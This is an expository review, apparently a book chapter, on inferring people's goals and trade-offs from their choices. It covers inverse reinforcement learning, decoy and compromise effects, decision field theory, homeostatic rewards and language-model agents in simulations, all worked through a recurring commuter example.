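The update rule settles on one of these pairs only because of where it starts. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that she will take the hard route half the time. Relative to the easy route, this means 0.5 units of approval and 1 unit of effort a morning, but the observed values are 0.7 and 1.4. With a step size of 0.1, the approval weight rises by 0.02 and the effort weight falls by 0.04. Each later step changes the weights in the same proportion, until they reach the pair in the first row, which implies that she enjoys effort. If the modeller had started from a different pair, the rule would have stopped at a different point on the line.

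Now suppose the modeller also observes her on mornings when nobody is watching, and she takes the hard route 10 per cent of the time. This gives a second equation:

−2 × effort weight = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20

The effort weight is therefore 1.10 and the approval weight 3.04, so a unit of approval is worth about 2.8 units of effort to her. With 100 mornings of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 0.8 to 1.4 for effort and about 2.3 to 3.8 for approval.

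These figures depend on the assumption that she gets no approval when she is alone. If a quarter of what the modeller calls approval is really her own pride, which she still feels when alone, the same two percentages imply weights of 1.61 for effort and 4.06 for approval.

### Whether behaviour can separate goals from mistakes

Some changes to a reward function never affect behaviour, so no observation can detect them. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of these changes in 1999. Suppose someone adds 4.5 points to the commuter's reward for reaching a certain bridge and subtracts 5 points at the next step, wherever she goes. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 5 points one step later is equivalent to losing 4.5 on arrival, so the changes cancel and she has no reason to alter her route. Arora and Doshi therefore advise against judging an inferred reward by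 how close its numbers are to the true ones. They prefer to judge it by how well the resulting behaviour does under the true reward, which a researcher can check in a simulation but not with a real commuter.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) raised a deeper problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour results from a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns a person's goals into actions, including mistaken ones. Many combinations of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. The commuter may dislike effort, like approval and usually choose what she likes most, or she may like effort, dislike approval and usually choose what she likes least. If the second planner is the exact reverse of the first, both explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, so even observing her for a lifetime in many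 cities would not distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour fails to identify what she wants, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. Another is that she wants nothing and her planner produces her behaviour anyway. A true account, with real goals and a long list of human biases, is likely to be more complicated than either.

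More plausible planners also change the estimates. Perhaps the commuter pays less attention to her route when she is alone, which halves her consistency parameter on those mornings. The same 70 and 10 per cent then imply an effort weight of 4.39 and an approval weight of 5.24. Observing her in another environment would help distinguish these weights from the original ones. If her colleagues could see her take a hard route but did not admire it, the original weights predict that she would take it on 10 per cent of mornings, and the new ones on about 1 per cent.

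So the argument allows inference if the modeller assumes something about rationality, and the assumption can be fairly weak, such as that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) study how to infer a person's attitude to risk when the person plans perfectly and the modeller knows the rewards. They prove that behaviour in one environment can still fit several attitudes that imply different behaviour elsewhere, but that knowing all the person's best policies in every possible environment determines the attitude completely. Nobody has such data, but the theorem shows that observing people in varied environments can remove the ambiguity that remains after the modeller has assumed how they plan.

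Another reply is to learn the planner too. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a neural network, and Lazzati and Metelli object that it takes a great many demonstrations, even across several environments. A modeller can also use evidence other than choices. If the commuter says that she hates hills and took a steep street by mistake, her statement counts against the theory that she loves hills, provided the modeller trusts it. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept this, since they claim that some such assumption has to come from outside the behaviour.

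Two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every environment are equally good for forecasting, but the choice between them matters to someone who wants to help the commuter. A helper who relied on the reversed explanation would recommend the steepest empty street.

### Estimates that keep the attributes apart

Driving is a natural case for separate attributes because drivers have to balance safety against progress. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) compares a weighted sum of the two with a threshold rule, under which a driver judges an action by its progress if it is safe enough and by its safety otherwise. The comparison uses drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing.

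In one example, a driver waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the two weights add up to 1, waiting is the better choice for any safety weight above 0.39. Observing this one decision therefore only narrows the safety weight to that range, and even this assumes that the driver correctly foresaw what the other car would do.

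A weighted sum could explain every encounter in the data, which is unsurprising because each decision gets its own weight. The threshold rule could explain between 57 and 100 per cent of encounters, depending on the place and on how the drivers reasoned about one another. The estimated safety weights clustered near the two extremes, and Sarkar and colleagues concluded that drivers tend to consider mostly safety or mostly progress. But their procedure selects the weights that give the chosen action the highest score, out of all those that fit. For the waiting driver it would select a safety weight of 1, so the clusters may come from the method.

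Predictions for encounters the model had not seen are better evidence. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model on 80 per cent of the encounters to predict the weight or threshold from the place, the manoeuvre, the speed and the assumed way of reasoning. On the remaining encounters, the predicted weights and thresholds predicted drivers' actions better than equal weights did, whichever way of reasoning they assumed. Weighted sums did better at the intersection and the roundabout, and the threshold rule did better at the crossing, where drivers were more cautious. A modeller may therefore need different rules for the same person in different places.

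A single reward can also hide a person's attitude to risk. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a person who has already earned either 0 or 100 euros can take a certain 50 euros or an even chance of 200 or nothing. If utility is the square root of total earnings, the two options are equally good for someone who has nothing, but the gamble is better for someone who has 100 euros (an expected utility of 13.7 against 12.2). If the utility is slightly more curved, she prefers the certain 50 euros when she has nothing and the gamble when she has 100 euros, so her choice depends on what she has earned so far.

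Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with money rewards. They measured misfit as the share of the best achievable utility lost under each person's plan.

| Assumed utility of total money | Average misfit |
|---|---|
| Square root (cautious) | 13% |
| Fitted to each person's answers about simple gambles | 22% |
| Straight line (indifferent to risk) | 28% |
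| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

They take the drop from 28 to 13 per cent as support for modelling caution separately, but part of the drop comes from how each curve scales losses. Someone who is certain to earn 64 euros when 100 were available faces no risk, yet gives up 36 per cent on the straight-line scale, 20 per cent on the square-root scale and 59 per cent on the squared scale. Of the three fixed curves, the square-root curve would therefore tend to give the smallest loss and the squared curve the largest for anyone who planned badly. Every curve also fitted two of the participants almost perfectly, so their answers revealed hardly anything about their attitude to risk.

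Wang, Sun and Zheng (2019), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, separated motives in a much larger dataset, three years of records from over 70,000 characters in the online game World of Warcraft. They gave each action separate rewards for motives such as advancement, competition, teamwork and relationships, based on earlier research on why people play. They assumed only that no alternative would have been better for a player on every motive. This amounts to saying that each player has some set of weights, rather than that all players maximise one common reward.

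The method predicted players' next actions with 85.5 per cent accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if the action came within five time steps. Earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning achieved 49 to 59 per cent. A simpler method that estimated the value of actions directly from the records achieved 75 per cent, so separating the motives probably explains only part of the improvement. The weights were plausible. Players at lower levels cared more about advancement, and members of guilds, which are lasting teams, cared more about teamwork and relationships. The weights on advancement and competition rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion of the game raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. That could mean that players' motives changed, or that the expansion gave players new ways to act on the motives they already had.

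When records from different people are mixed together without labels, one set of weights may describe none of them. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, alternates between assigning each record to a group with similar goals and re-estimating each group's reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also infers hard limits that everyone shares. In its simulated grid, one kind of traveller prefers grass and another prefers rocks, but neither can cross water. From 20 mixed routes, the method learned both sets of preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden.

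It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them. This risk is built into the method, since forbidding an unvisited square rules out routes that nobody took and so makes the observed routes more likely. The method therefore has to ignore improvements in likelihood below a chosen threshold. Similarly, a modeller who never sees the commuter on the motorway bridge can't be sure whether the law forbids cycling there or she dislikes it.

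On a small grid, the method's average squared error in locating the limits was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Allowing separate preferences contributed little to this accuracy. With one set of weights for everyone, the error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two sets, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. Two sets of weights described the routes slightly better. The method has not yet been tested on real travellers, and its user must specify in advance how many kinds of traveller there are.

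### How people separate costs from rewards

People solve a version of this problem whenever they explain someone else's behaviour. If a colleague does not fetch a coffee from upstairs, she may not want one, or she may have a bad knee. Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum (2016) proposed that people interpret such behaviour with a "naive utility calculus", assuming that others maximise rewards minus costs and inferring the two separately.

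Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested this in 2015 with five- and six-year-olds, who watched puppets choose between treats that were easy or hard to reach. The children used what they knew about a puppet's tastes to infer how well it could climb, and used differences in difficulty to infer its tastes. A puppet that takes a cracker from a low box instead of a biscuit from a high one may prefer crackers. If the child already knows that the puppet prefers biscuits, the more likely explanation is that it finds climbing hard. The child has fixed one unknown to solve for the other, as the modeller did by observing the commuter without an audience.

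Younger children seem to make simpler inferences of the same kind. In another study from 2015, Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz showed toddlers two characters who both refused to help. The toddlers still preferred the more competent one, but judged the less competent one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for that character. In a 2017 study by Shari Liu and colleagues, ten-month-old infants watched a character cross a higher barrier for one goal than for another. The infants looked longer when the character later chose the goal it had worked less hard for. Looking time is an indirect measure, but the result suggests that the infants treated effort as a sign of how much the character valued each goal.

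This evidence supports keeping costs and rewards separate in a model of how people understand one another. But a child who assumes that a puppet acts sensibly makes the kind of assumption about planners that Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid.

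## Checking the model against choices that fixed weights cannot explain

Every method of estimating weights assumes something about how people choose, and a model can fit past choices well even if that assumption is wrong. To find such mistakes, the modeller has to predict choices that were not used to estimate the weights.

### Four checks

The simplest check is to fit the model to some of the commuter's mornings and predict the rest. A list of totals would predict them as well as the full model, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the attributes are right. The modeller also needs to know how accurate a prediction could be, since part of the commuter's behaviour is random. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, estimate this limit for their experiments by combining a neural network with existing models of choice. This lets them report how much of the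 predictable variation their theory captures.

A harder check is to change or remove an attribute. The original weights predicted that the commuter would drive on 88 per cent of mornings if nobody saw her arrive. Suppose she drives on only 70 per cent. The cause could be pride that needs no audience (here, half of what the modeller called approval) or lower consistency (a parameter of 5.4 instead of 10). Both explanations predict that she takes the bus on 23 per cent of mornings and cycles on 6 or 7 per cent. The modeller could separate them by offering her two buses that differ only in comfort. Pride can't affect that choice, so if she picks the more comfortable bus less reliably than before, her consistency has fallen.

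Adding an option, such as the electric bicycle, tests the choice rule as well as the weights. If she rides it on about 51 per cent of mornings, but only on mornings when she would otherwise have ridden the ordinary bicycle, the weights may be fine and the logit rule wrong.

The modeller can also offer her the same choice twice. For the bicycle and the car, whose totals differ by 0.06, the logit rule predicts that her two answers will differ 46 per cent of the time. Repeating the choice also shows whether the percentages describe one person's changes of mind or differences between people. If a hundred commuters with the same scores each repeated their first answer, the bus's 37 per cent would describe differences between people.

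### An older car in the garage

Suppose the commuter also has an older car that scores 0.8 for ease, 0.7 for comfort and 0.1 for approval. Her usual car is better on ease and comfort and equal on approval, so it dominates the older one, which she has no reason to take. Psychologists call such an option a decoy.

| Option | Total | Share before | Share predicted with the older car |
|---|---|---|---|
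| Cycle | 0.52 | 22% | 19% |
| Bus | 0.57 | 37% | 32% |
| Car | 0.58 | 41% | 35% |
| Older car | 0.49 | – | 14% |

If she ignores the older car, the other shares stay where they were and the prediction is wrong. A rise in the usual car's share above 41 per cent would be a more serious failure. A new option adds a positive term to the denominator of the logit formula and leaves the numerator unchanged, so every existing option's share has to fall, whatever the weights. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, explain that most models of random choice, including elimination by aspects, share a weaker restriction called regularity, which means that adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one. Letting weights vary between people, as mixed logit does, would not allow such a rise either.

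A rise could still be consistent with fixed weights. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu, but becomes willing to order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. As with Sen's guest and the best chair, the modeller can account for this by including the menu in the description of the outcome.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

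Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for a camera and televisions. Each option was described by two numbers, such as price and quality for beer. One six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 was clearly worse than the first beer but not clearly worse than the second. On average, adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by 9.2 percentage points. This increase is known as the attraction effect. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points (56 per cent with a decoy and 53 without), perhaps because they repeated their earlier answers.

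Decoys raised the favoured option's share by 13 points when they matched its strength but were even worse on its weakness. The rise was only 4 points, which could be chance, when they shared its weakness but had less of its strength. The commuter's older car is of this second, less effective kind. A better test would use a car that is as easy and comfortable as her usual one but has an approval score of 0 because her colleagues despise it. The modeller would need about 230 mornings with the decoy and 230 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13-point rise at the 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a 4-point rise would take about 2,400 of each.

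The compromise effect is a tendency to favour an option when it lies between two extremes. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested it with 372 students and found that an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle one. In the clearest case, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent chance. They also saw a third battery that they could not choose. The 12-hour battery's share was 66 per cent when the third battery was safer and shorter-lived than both, and 40 per cent when the third was riskier and longer-lived than both. Students were choosing between the same two batteries each time, so fixed totals for those batteries cannot explain the difference.

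Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. This made the attraction effect about 17 points larger but hardly changed the compromise effect. A dominated option gives people an argument for the option that dominates it, and that argument does not depend on anyone's taste. A commuter who has to defend her choice of car to her colleagues might welcome such an argument. Part of the attraction effect may therefore come from a wish for approval. The modeller could test this by having people choose without an audience.

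The similarity effect works in the opposite direction, since a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. The red and blue buses are one example. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) discusses an older one by the economist Gerard Debreu, in which a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony should mainly draw buyers from the first. Under the similarity effect, adding the older car should make people choose the usual car less often, whereas under the attraction effect they should choose it more often.

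These effects count against multi-attribute models with fixed weights as well as single-reward models. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* explains that they rule out any model that gives each option one number and makes its chance of being chosen rise with that number and fall with the other options' numbers. This includes a weighted sum with fixed weights fed into the logit rule. But a modeller who kept the attributes can still see which option dominates which, or which lies in the middle, and so can predict where the effects should occur.

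### When the effects disappear

The attraction effect seems to depend on presenting attributes as numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could judge at least one attribute without a number, such as by tasting or seeing it, and found no attraction effect in any of them. They then directly compared presentation with and without numbers.

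| Options | Presentation | Favoured option's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

The fall in the last row could be chance, and it did not recur when Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 4,033 people online, though the effect of the decoy with ratings did. They also tried to replicate the five studies they knew of that had found an attraction effect with more realistic options, and failed each time. One possible reason is that people find it harder to see that one photograph is worse than another in every relevant way. Huber and colleagues had already suspected that decoys work less well when the dominance is less obvious.

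The commuter knows how her car feels without reading a score of 0.9. A survey that prints scores on cards could therefore produce an attraction effect that never occurs when she actually chooses how to commute.

Some reported context effects may also be artefacts of the statistical analysis. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, give the example of someone who chooses between the same two options in two sets, each favouring a different one. In the first set, the person chooses the favoured option 30 times and its rival 20 times. In the second, they choose the favoured option 10 times and its rival 15 times. The favoured option's share is 60 per cent in the first set and 40 per cent in the second, so the average is 50 per cent and there is no effect. Pooling the choices gives 40 out of 75,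 or 53 per cent, which looks like a small effect. They reanalysed five published datasets and reached partly different conclusions from the original studies. However, in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, dominated decoys did shift people's choices between gambles, and extreme options did so to a lesser extent.

### Attention that moves between attributes

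Multi-alternative decision field theory explains all three effects by describing how a person deliberates. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, set out the steps:

1. At each moment, the person attends to one attribute, chosen at random with a fixed probability for each.
2. Each option gains or loses according to how its score on that attribute compares with the average of the other options' scores.
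3. The person carries over most of the preference built up so far, and similar options inhibit each other.
4. The process stops after a set time, or when one option's preference reaches a threshold.

For the commuter's original three options, the gains and losses are as follows.

| Attribute she attends to | Cycle | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Comfort | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
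| Approval | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.70 |

Suppose for now that she carries over 90 per cent of each preference and that there is no inhibition. If she thinks of ease and then comfort, the car leads with 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.00. If she thinks of ease and then approval, the car falls to −0.25 and the bus leads with 0.23. Her choice can therefore vary from day to day even if her scores and attention probabilities stay the same.

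Similar options gain preference at the same moments and therefore compete with each other to be chosen, which produces the similarity effect. The attraction effect comes from inhibition. With attention probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the older car loses about 0.07 per step on average, and its preference tends to become negative. Inhibition subtracts a multiple of that preference from the other options, so a negative preference raises them. The usual car gains most because it is the most similar to the older car. Inhibition also produces the compromise effect, because it makes the two extreme options tend to rise and fall together and compete with each other.

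Glazier and colleagues prove that decision field theory can produce choice probabilities that a weighted average of objectives cannot. Suppose one objective gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and another gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average leaves the middle action at 1/3 and at least one of the others at 1/3 or more, so the middle action is never the single most probable one. Decision field theory can make it the most probable. In simulations, an artificial agent that used the theory reached its goal in fewer steps and broke fewer constraints than one that averaged. The simulations did not compare either agent with people, so they are no evidence that the theory describes human choice.

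### Comparisons that are hard to make

Shubatt and Yang's model, in the version of October 2026, keeps fixed weights and changes the noise. A person gets an uncertain impression of which of two options is better, and the impression is less reliable when the options involve sharper trade-offs. For options with several attributes, the ease of comparison depends on the ratio

gap between the totals ÷ sum of the weighted differences on each attribute, ignoring their signs

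The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other, and near 0 when large advantages almost cancel large disadvantages.

| Pair | Gap between totals | Sum of weighted differences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and bus | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Car and bicycle | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Bus and bicycle | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Bus and older car | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Car and older car | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

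The logit rule depends only on the gap in utility. It predicts that she would choose the usual car over the older one 71 per cent of the time, and the bus over the older car 69 per cent of the time, as if these choices were about equally hard. In Shubatt and Yang's model, choosing between the two cars is as easy as any choice can be. The logit rule also predicts that she would choose more consistently between the car and the bicycle than between the bus and the bicycle, whereas Shubatt and Yang's model predicts the opposite.

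The attraction effect follows if the person learns from every comparison. Suppose the commuter can't tell whether the bus or the usual car is better, but sees that the usual car beats the older one. If she knows nothing else, three rankings are equally likely, with the bus first, second or third. The usual car beats the bus in two of them, so she takes the car. More generally, Shubatt and Yang prove that when two options are hard enough to compare, adding a worse option makes the person more likely to choose whichever of the two is easier to compare with it.

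In a test of the basic idea, people chose the cheaper of two phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use was known. The plans had two to four kinds of fee, and every choice had a correct answer. Each person made 50 choices, including 10 repeated problems. People contradicted themselves about 5 per cent of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often for the sharpest trade-offs. The pattern was the same after allowing for how much money was at stake, so it did not arise just because some plans cost nearly the same. Still, the ratio explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether a particular person changed their answer to a particular problem, though much of that variation is bound to be chance.

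The model does better at predicting how often people choose each plan, capturing 70 per cent of the predictable variation. It captures over 90 per cent in choices between gambles and between payments at different dates. These are strong results for a model with few free parameters. But the phone plans mainly test whether people can do the sums for someone else, whereas the commuter may be unsure what she wants. The experiments also covered only choices between two options and valuations, so the evidence for the explanation of decoys comes from earlier studies such as Huber's.

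In a further experiment, people ranked gambles differently depending on how the question was asked. Most people preferred a 94 per cent chance of $4.75 to a 19 per cent chance of $23.50, and made similar choices between other safe and risky gambles. When they priced the gambles in money, they gave the risky ones higher values on average. Shubatt and Yang explain that a risky gamble is hard to compare with a sure payment, so people place it too near the middle of the list of prices. When people instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be just as good, they again valued the safe gambles more highly. A modeller who asks the commuter to price a hard ride could likewise get an answer that depends partly on the range of prices on the list.

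### One scale in the brain or several goals

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about whether the brain values all goods on one scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that it does, and that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracks the value of goods as different as food and money in this common currency. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, emphasise that value depends on a person's current state and goals. They point out that an animal has to work out for itself what an apple is worth, which depends on how hungry it is, because nature doesn't supply rewards the way a video game supplies points.

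They build on an older theory in which the body has target levels for food, water and warmth, and a reward is whatever brings the animal closer to them. They propose that people also form targets for things like financial stability and moral worth. If the commuter is 3 units short of rest and 1 unit short of approval, her distance from both targets together is √(3² + 1²), or 3.16. A unit of rest reduces that distance by 0.93, and a unit of approval reduces it by only 0.16. After she has gained two units of rest, another unit of either is worth the same, so her trade-off rate has changed even though her targets are fixed.

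Ordinary experiments can easily miss the difference between reducing the distance to a target and collecting a simple reward. When a thirsty animal can get only water, the reduction in distance equals the amount of water it drinks, so it looks like a simple reward. The difference appears as the animal approaches its target, but the researcher has usually ended the session by then.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The distance to several targets is one number, so a brain area that tracked it would look like a common currency. Evidence of a common scale in the brain would therefore not show that the attributes are unnecessary. As with hunger earlier, a single reward could represent the distance to several targets if the description of the situation included the distance to each one. Juechems and Summerfield object that moods and moral attitudes are hard to treat as part of an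 agent's environment, but a modeller can include them in the description without claiming that they are outside the agent's head. Targets also explain why a tired commuter values ease more, but not why an older car in the garage should matter.

### Noise, context or a new rule

If the usual car's share does rise, lowering the consistency parameter won't help, because that only pushes all four shares towards 25 per cent. Shubatt and Yang's kind of noise can produce a rise while preserving the weights and the trade-off rate of 0.75. But choice frequencies would then no longer measure strength of preference directly. Suppose she chooses the usual car over the older one 98 per cent of the time. The logit rule, with the same parameter, would put the gap between their totals at 0.39 instead of 0.09, so an easy comparison would look like a strong preference. This approach also treats a decoy's influence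 as an error, but nobody can check the commuter's choice against a correct answer, as they could with the phone plans.

A modeller can instead let an option's utility depend on the other options available. *DeepHalo* (2026) splits that utility into a part that doesn't depend on the other options and corrections for the presence of each other option, each pair of them, and so on. A negative correction when a similar option is present produces the similarity effect, and a positive correction to a middle option when both extremes are present produces the compromise effect. With four ways to travel, there could be 28 corrections, compared with three weights in the original model. Unless the corrections depend on attributes, they can't be used to predict the effect of an option that the modeller has never observed.

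Letting the weights depend on the range of scores on offer takes far fewer numbers. In the phone-plan data, one such model, called relative thinking, explained 34 per cent of the variation in choice rates, about as much as Shubatt and Yang's model, which explained 36 per cent. Combining the two explained 42 per cent, so each probably captures something the other misses. But Huber and colleagues found that widening the range further did not strengthen the effect, which suggests that range is not the whole explanation. The commuter's trade-off rate between ease and approval would also vary with the set of options instead of being fixed.

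A different choice rule may account for one effect but not another. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule that adds up an option's ranks on the attributes that get attention. A decoy can raise the rank of the option that dominates it, so the rule allows the attraction effect. But the rule can't make a compromise the most popular choice, because a middle option ranked second on both attributes has no overall advantage over rivals ranked first on one and third on the other.

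Decision field theory can produce both effects, but Glazier and colleagues prove that, with as many attributes as options, it can reproduce any set of choice probabilities. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless the modeller fixes the attributes in advance. Its attention probabilities are also not trade-off rates. If a commuter thinks about approval 40 per cent of the time, we cannot infer from that how much approval they would give up for an easier ride.

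The results with photographs and drinks give the modeller little reason to accept any of these drawbacks when modelling the commuter's real mornings, until a new option has actually raised an old one's share. But if the modeller uses a survey with printed scores to predict how she will travel, the cards should leave out dominated trips and vary which trip is in the middle.

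## Writing the reward for simulated people

The commuter's weights describe one choice at one time of day. Simulating traffic or a whole city requires artificial people who act for days and whose needs change during that time. A simulated commuter who has just slept for nine hours should not go straight back to bed, however much weight the modeller puts on rest.

### Rewards that depend on need

Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn the theory of bodily target levels mentioned earlier into a formula:

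distance = (sum over all needs of |target − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = distance before an action − distance after it

If n and m are both 2, this is the straight-line distance used earlier. Suppose the commuter's targets for rest and company are both 10. At rest 4 and company 8, her distance from the targets is √(6² + 2²), or 6.32. A nap that adds 3 to rest reduces the distance to √(3² + 2²), or 3.61, so the reward for the nap is 2.72.

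| Present levels | Nap (+3 rest) | Chat (+2 company) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest 4, company 8 | 2.72 | 0.32 |
| Rest 9, company 8 | −0.59 | 1.24 |

At rest 9, the same nap takes her past the target, so its reward is negative. The reward for the chat is almost four times as large as before, although she is no lonelier. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

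Fixed weights on rest and company cannot produce this table. The nap would always earn three times the weight on rest, and the chat twice the weight on company, so the commuter would prefer the same one whether she was tired or rested. A single reward can produce the table if the description of her situation includes her current levels of both rest and company.

The reward also depends on the exponents n and m. If both are 2 and company is at its target, a nap that raises rest from 4 to 7 earns 3, and so does one that raises it from 7 to 10. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and m larger than 1, so that a nap earns more when the agent is more tired. With n at 4 and m at 2, the first nap earns 27 and the second earns 9. The agent also becomes cautious, because at rest 4 a certain gain of 3 earns 27, while an even chance of gaining 6 or nothing earns 18 on average.

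Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising the discounted sum of these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted sum of distances, as long as the discount factor is below 1. At exactly 1, the rewards add up to the first distance minus the last, whatever happens in between. A simulated person who stayed exhausted all week and recovered on Sunday would then score as well as one who slept every night. Discounting the second distance inside the reward formula is worse, because over a long simulation everything cancels except the starting distance, as in the earlier bridge example, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

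The rule can also make an agent act before a need arises. In one experiment, a cue preceded daily ethanol injections that lowered animals' body temperature. The drop faded over eight days, and when the cue came without ethanol on the ninth, their temperature rose above normal. An agent that followed the rule learned the same response in simulation. But most of this evidence concerns animals and physical needs. Unlike body temperature, a person's target for company can't be measured with an instrument, so the modeller has to infer it from behaviour.

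### One learner or one for each need

Keramati and Gutkin's rule combines all the needs into one reward before the agent learns anything. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares this arrangement with an agent that has a separate learner for each need. The simulated world is a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent sees the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. The levels start at 0.5, have targets of 5, and fall by 0.004 at every step, so an agent that stays in one corner satisfies one need while the other three levels keep falling. The agent has a single life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

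The single learner received Keramati and Gutkin's reward, with n = 4 and m = 2. In the other agent, each of the four learners received a reward only for its own need and estimated the long-run value of every move. The agent added the four estimates and made the move with the highest sum. Both agents therefore reduced their needs to one number, but the second did so only when choosing a move.

The single learner did better with a longer period of random moves at the start, but the four learners matched or beat the best single learners with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that whenever one learner determines the move, it takes the others to places they would not have chosen, so they explore without trying to. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20. The single learner then failed to keep the other three needs near their targets, while the four learners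 were hardly affected. A fuller version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in various environments and finds that separate learners also coped well as the number of needs grew.

The reward formula may explain part of the result with the fixed level. A level of 20 is 15 units from its target, and in the single learner's formula a gap that large makes changes in the other needs count for very little. If one other need is a unit short and the rest are on target, restoring that unit earns the single learner about 0.002 instead of the usual 1, while the separate learner for that need still earns 1. A fairer test would have rewarded the single learner with the sum of the four separate rewards.

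All this evidence comes from simulations, so it does not show that people have separate learners. A modeller who only needs agents to behave like commuters after training may not care how quickly they learned.

### Giving a language model needs and values

Many recent simulations of daily life skip this training and use a language model to choose each agent's actions. These agents usually have no reward function. The modeller describes their needs or values in the prompt, and the model weighs them in a way nobody has written down.

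In *Humanoid Agents*, Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023) gave each agent five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy) on a scale from 0 to 10. They set by hand how fast the needs decline, so that the needs would noticeably affect behaviour. When a need falls to 3 or below, the program converts it to a phrase such as "very hungry" and uses the language model to determine whether to change the agent's plan. The program also uses the model to determine which activities satisfy which needs.

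To check those judgments, three volunteers labelled the activities of one simulated day. They agreed closely with the model about eating. But the model counted 34 per cent of activities as good for the agent's health, and the volunteers only 5 per cent, partly because one agent was a pharmacist and the model counted other people's medicine as good for his own health. In a second test, agents started the day with one need at zero. Those who started unwell spent 156 per cent more time on their health, but those who started bored spent 9 per cent less time on fun. Wang and colleagues explain that agents already enjoyed themselves for 11 of the 18 simulated hours. Neither test compared the agents' days with those of real people.

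Desire-driven agents, such as D2A, plan the whole day around internal needs instead of using needs to revise a plan. The language model suggests activities, and the agent looks for one that serves its needs. *Who and Where Am I?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) specifies even less. Its agent gets a profile with a profession and a personality, and the language model generates passing desires from the profile and what the agent has seen. Because the desires have no numbers, a modeller can adjust little except the wording.

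*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) simulates 1,000 residents of Tokyo with four needs. Each need has a threshold, and if several fall below their thresholds, the agent attends to hunger first, then safety, tiredness and company. The rule is lexicographic, so a slightly hungry agent eats before it talks to anyone, however lonely it is. A language model sets the starting levels of the needs, fills in free time and chooses transport. It would choose between bicycle, bus and car for the commuter after receiving the distance, the time, the weather and a description of her. Bougie and Watanabe call this an "implicit utility function", but it has no stated weights, so nobody can read a trade-off rate from it.

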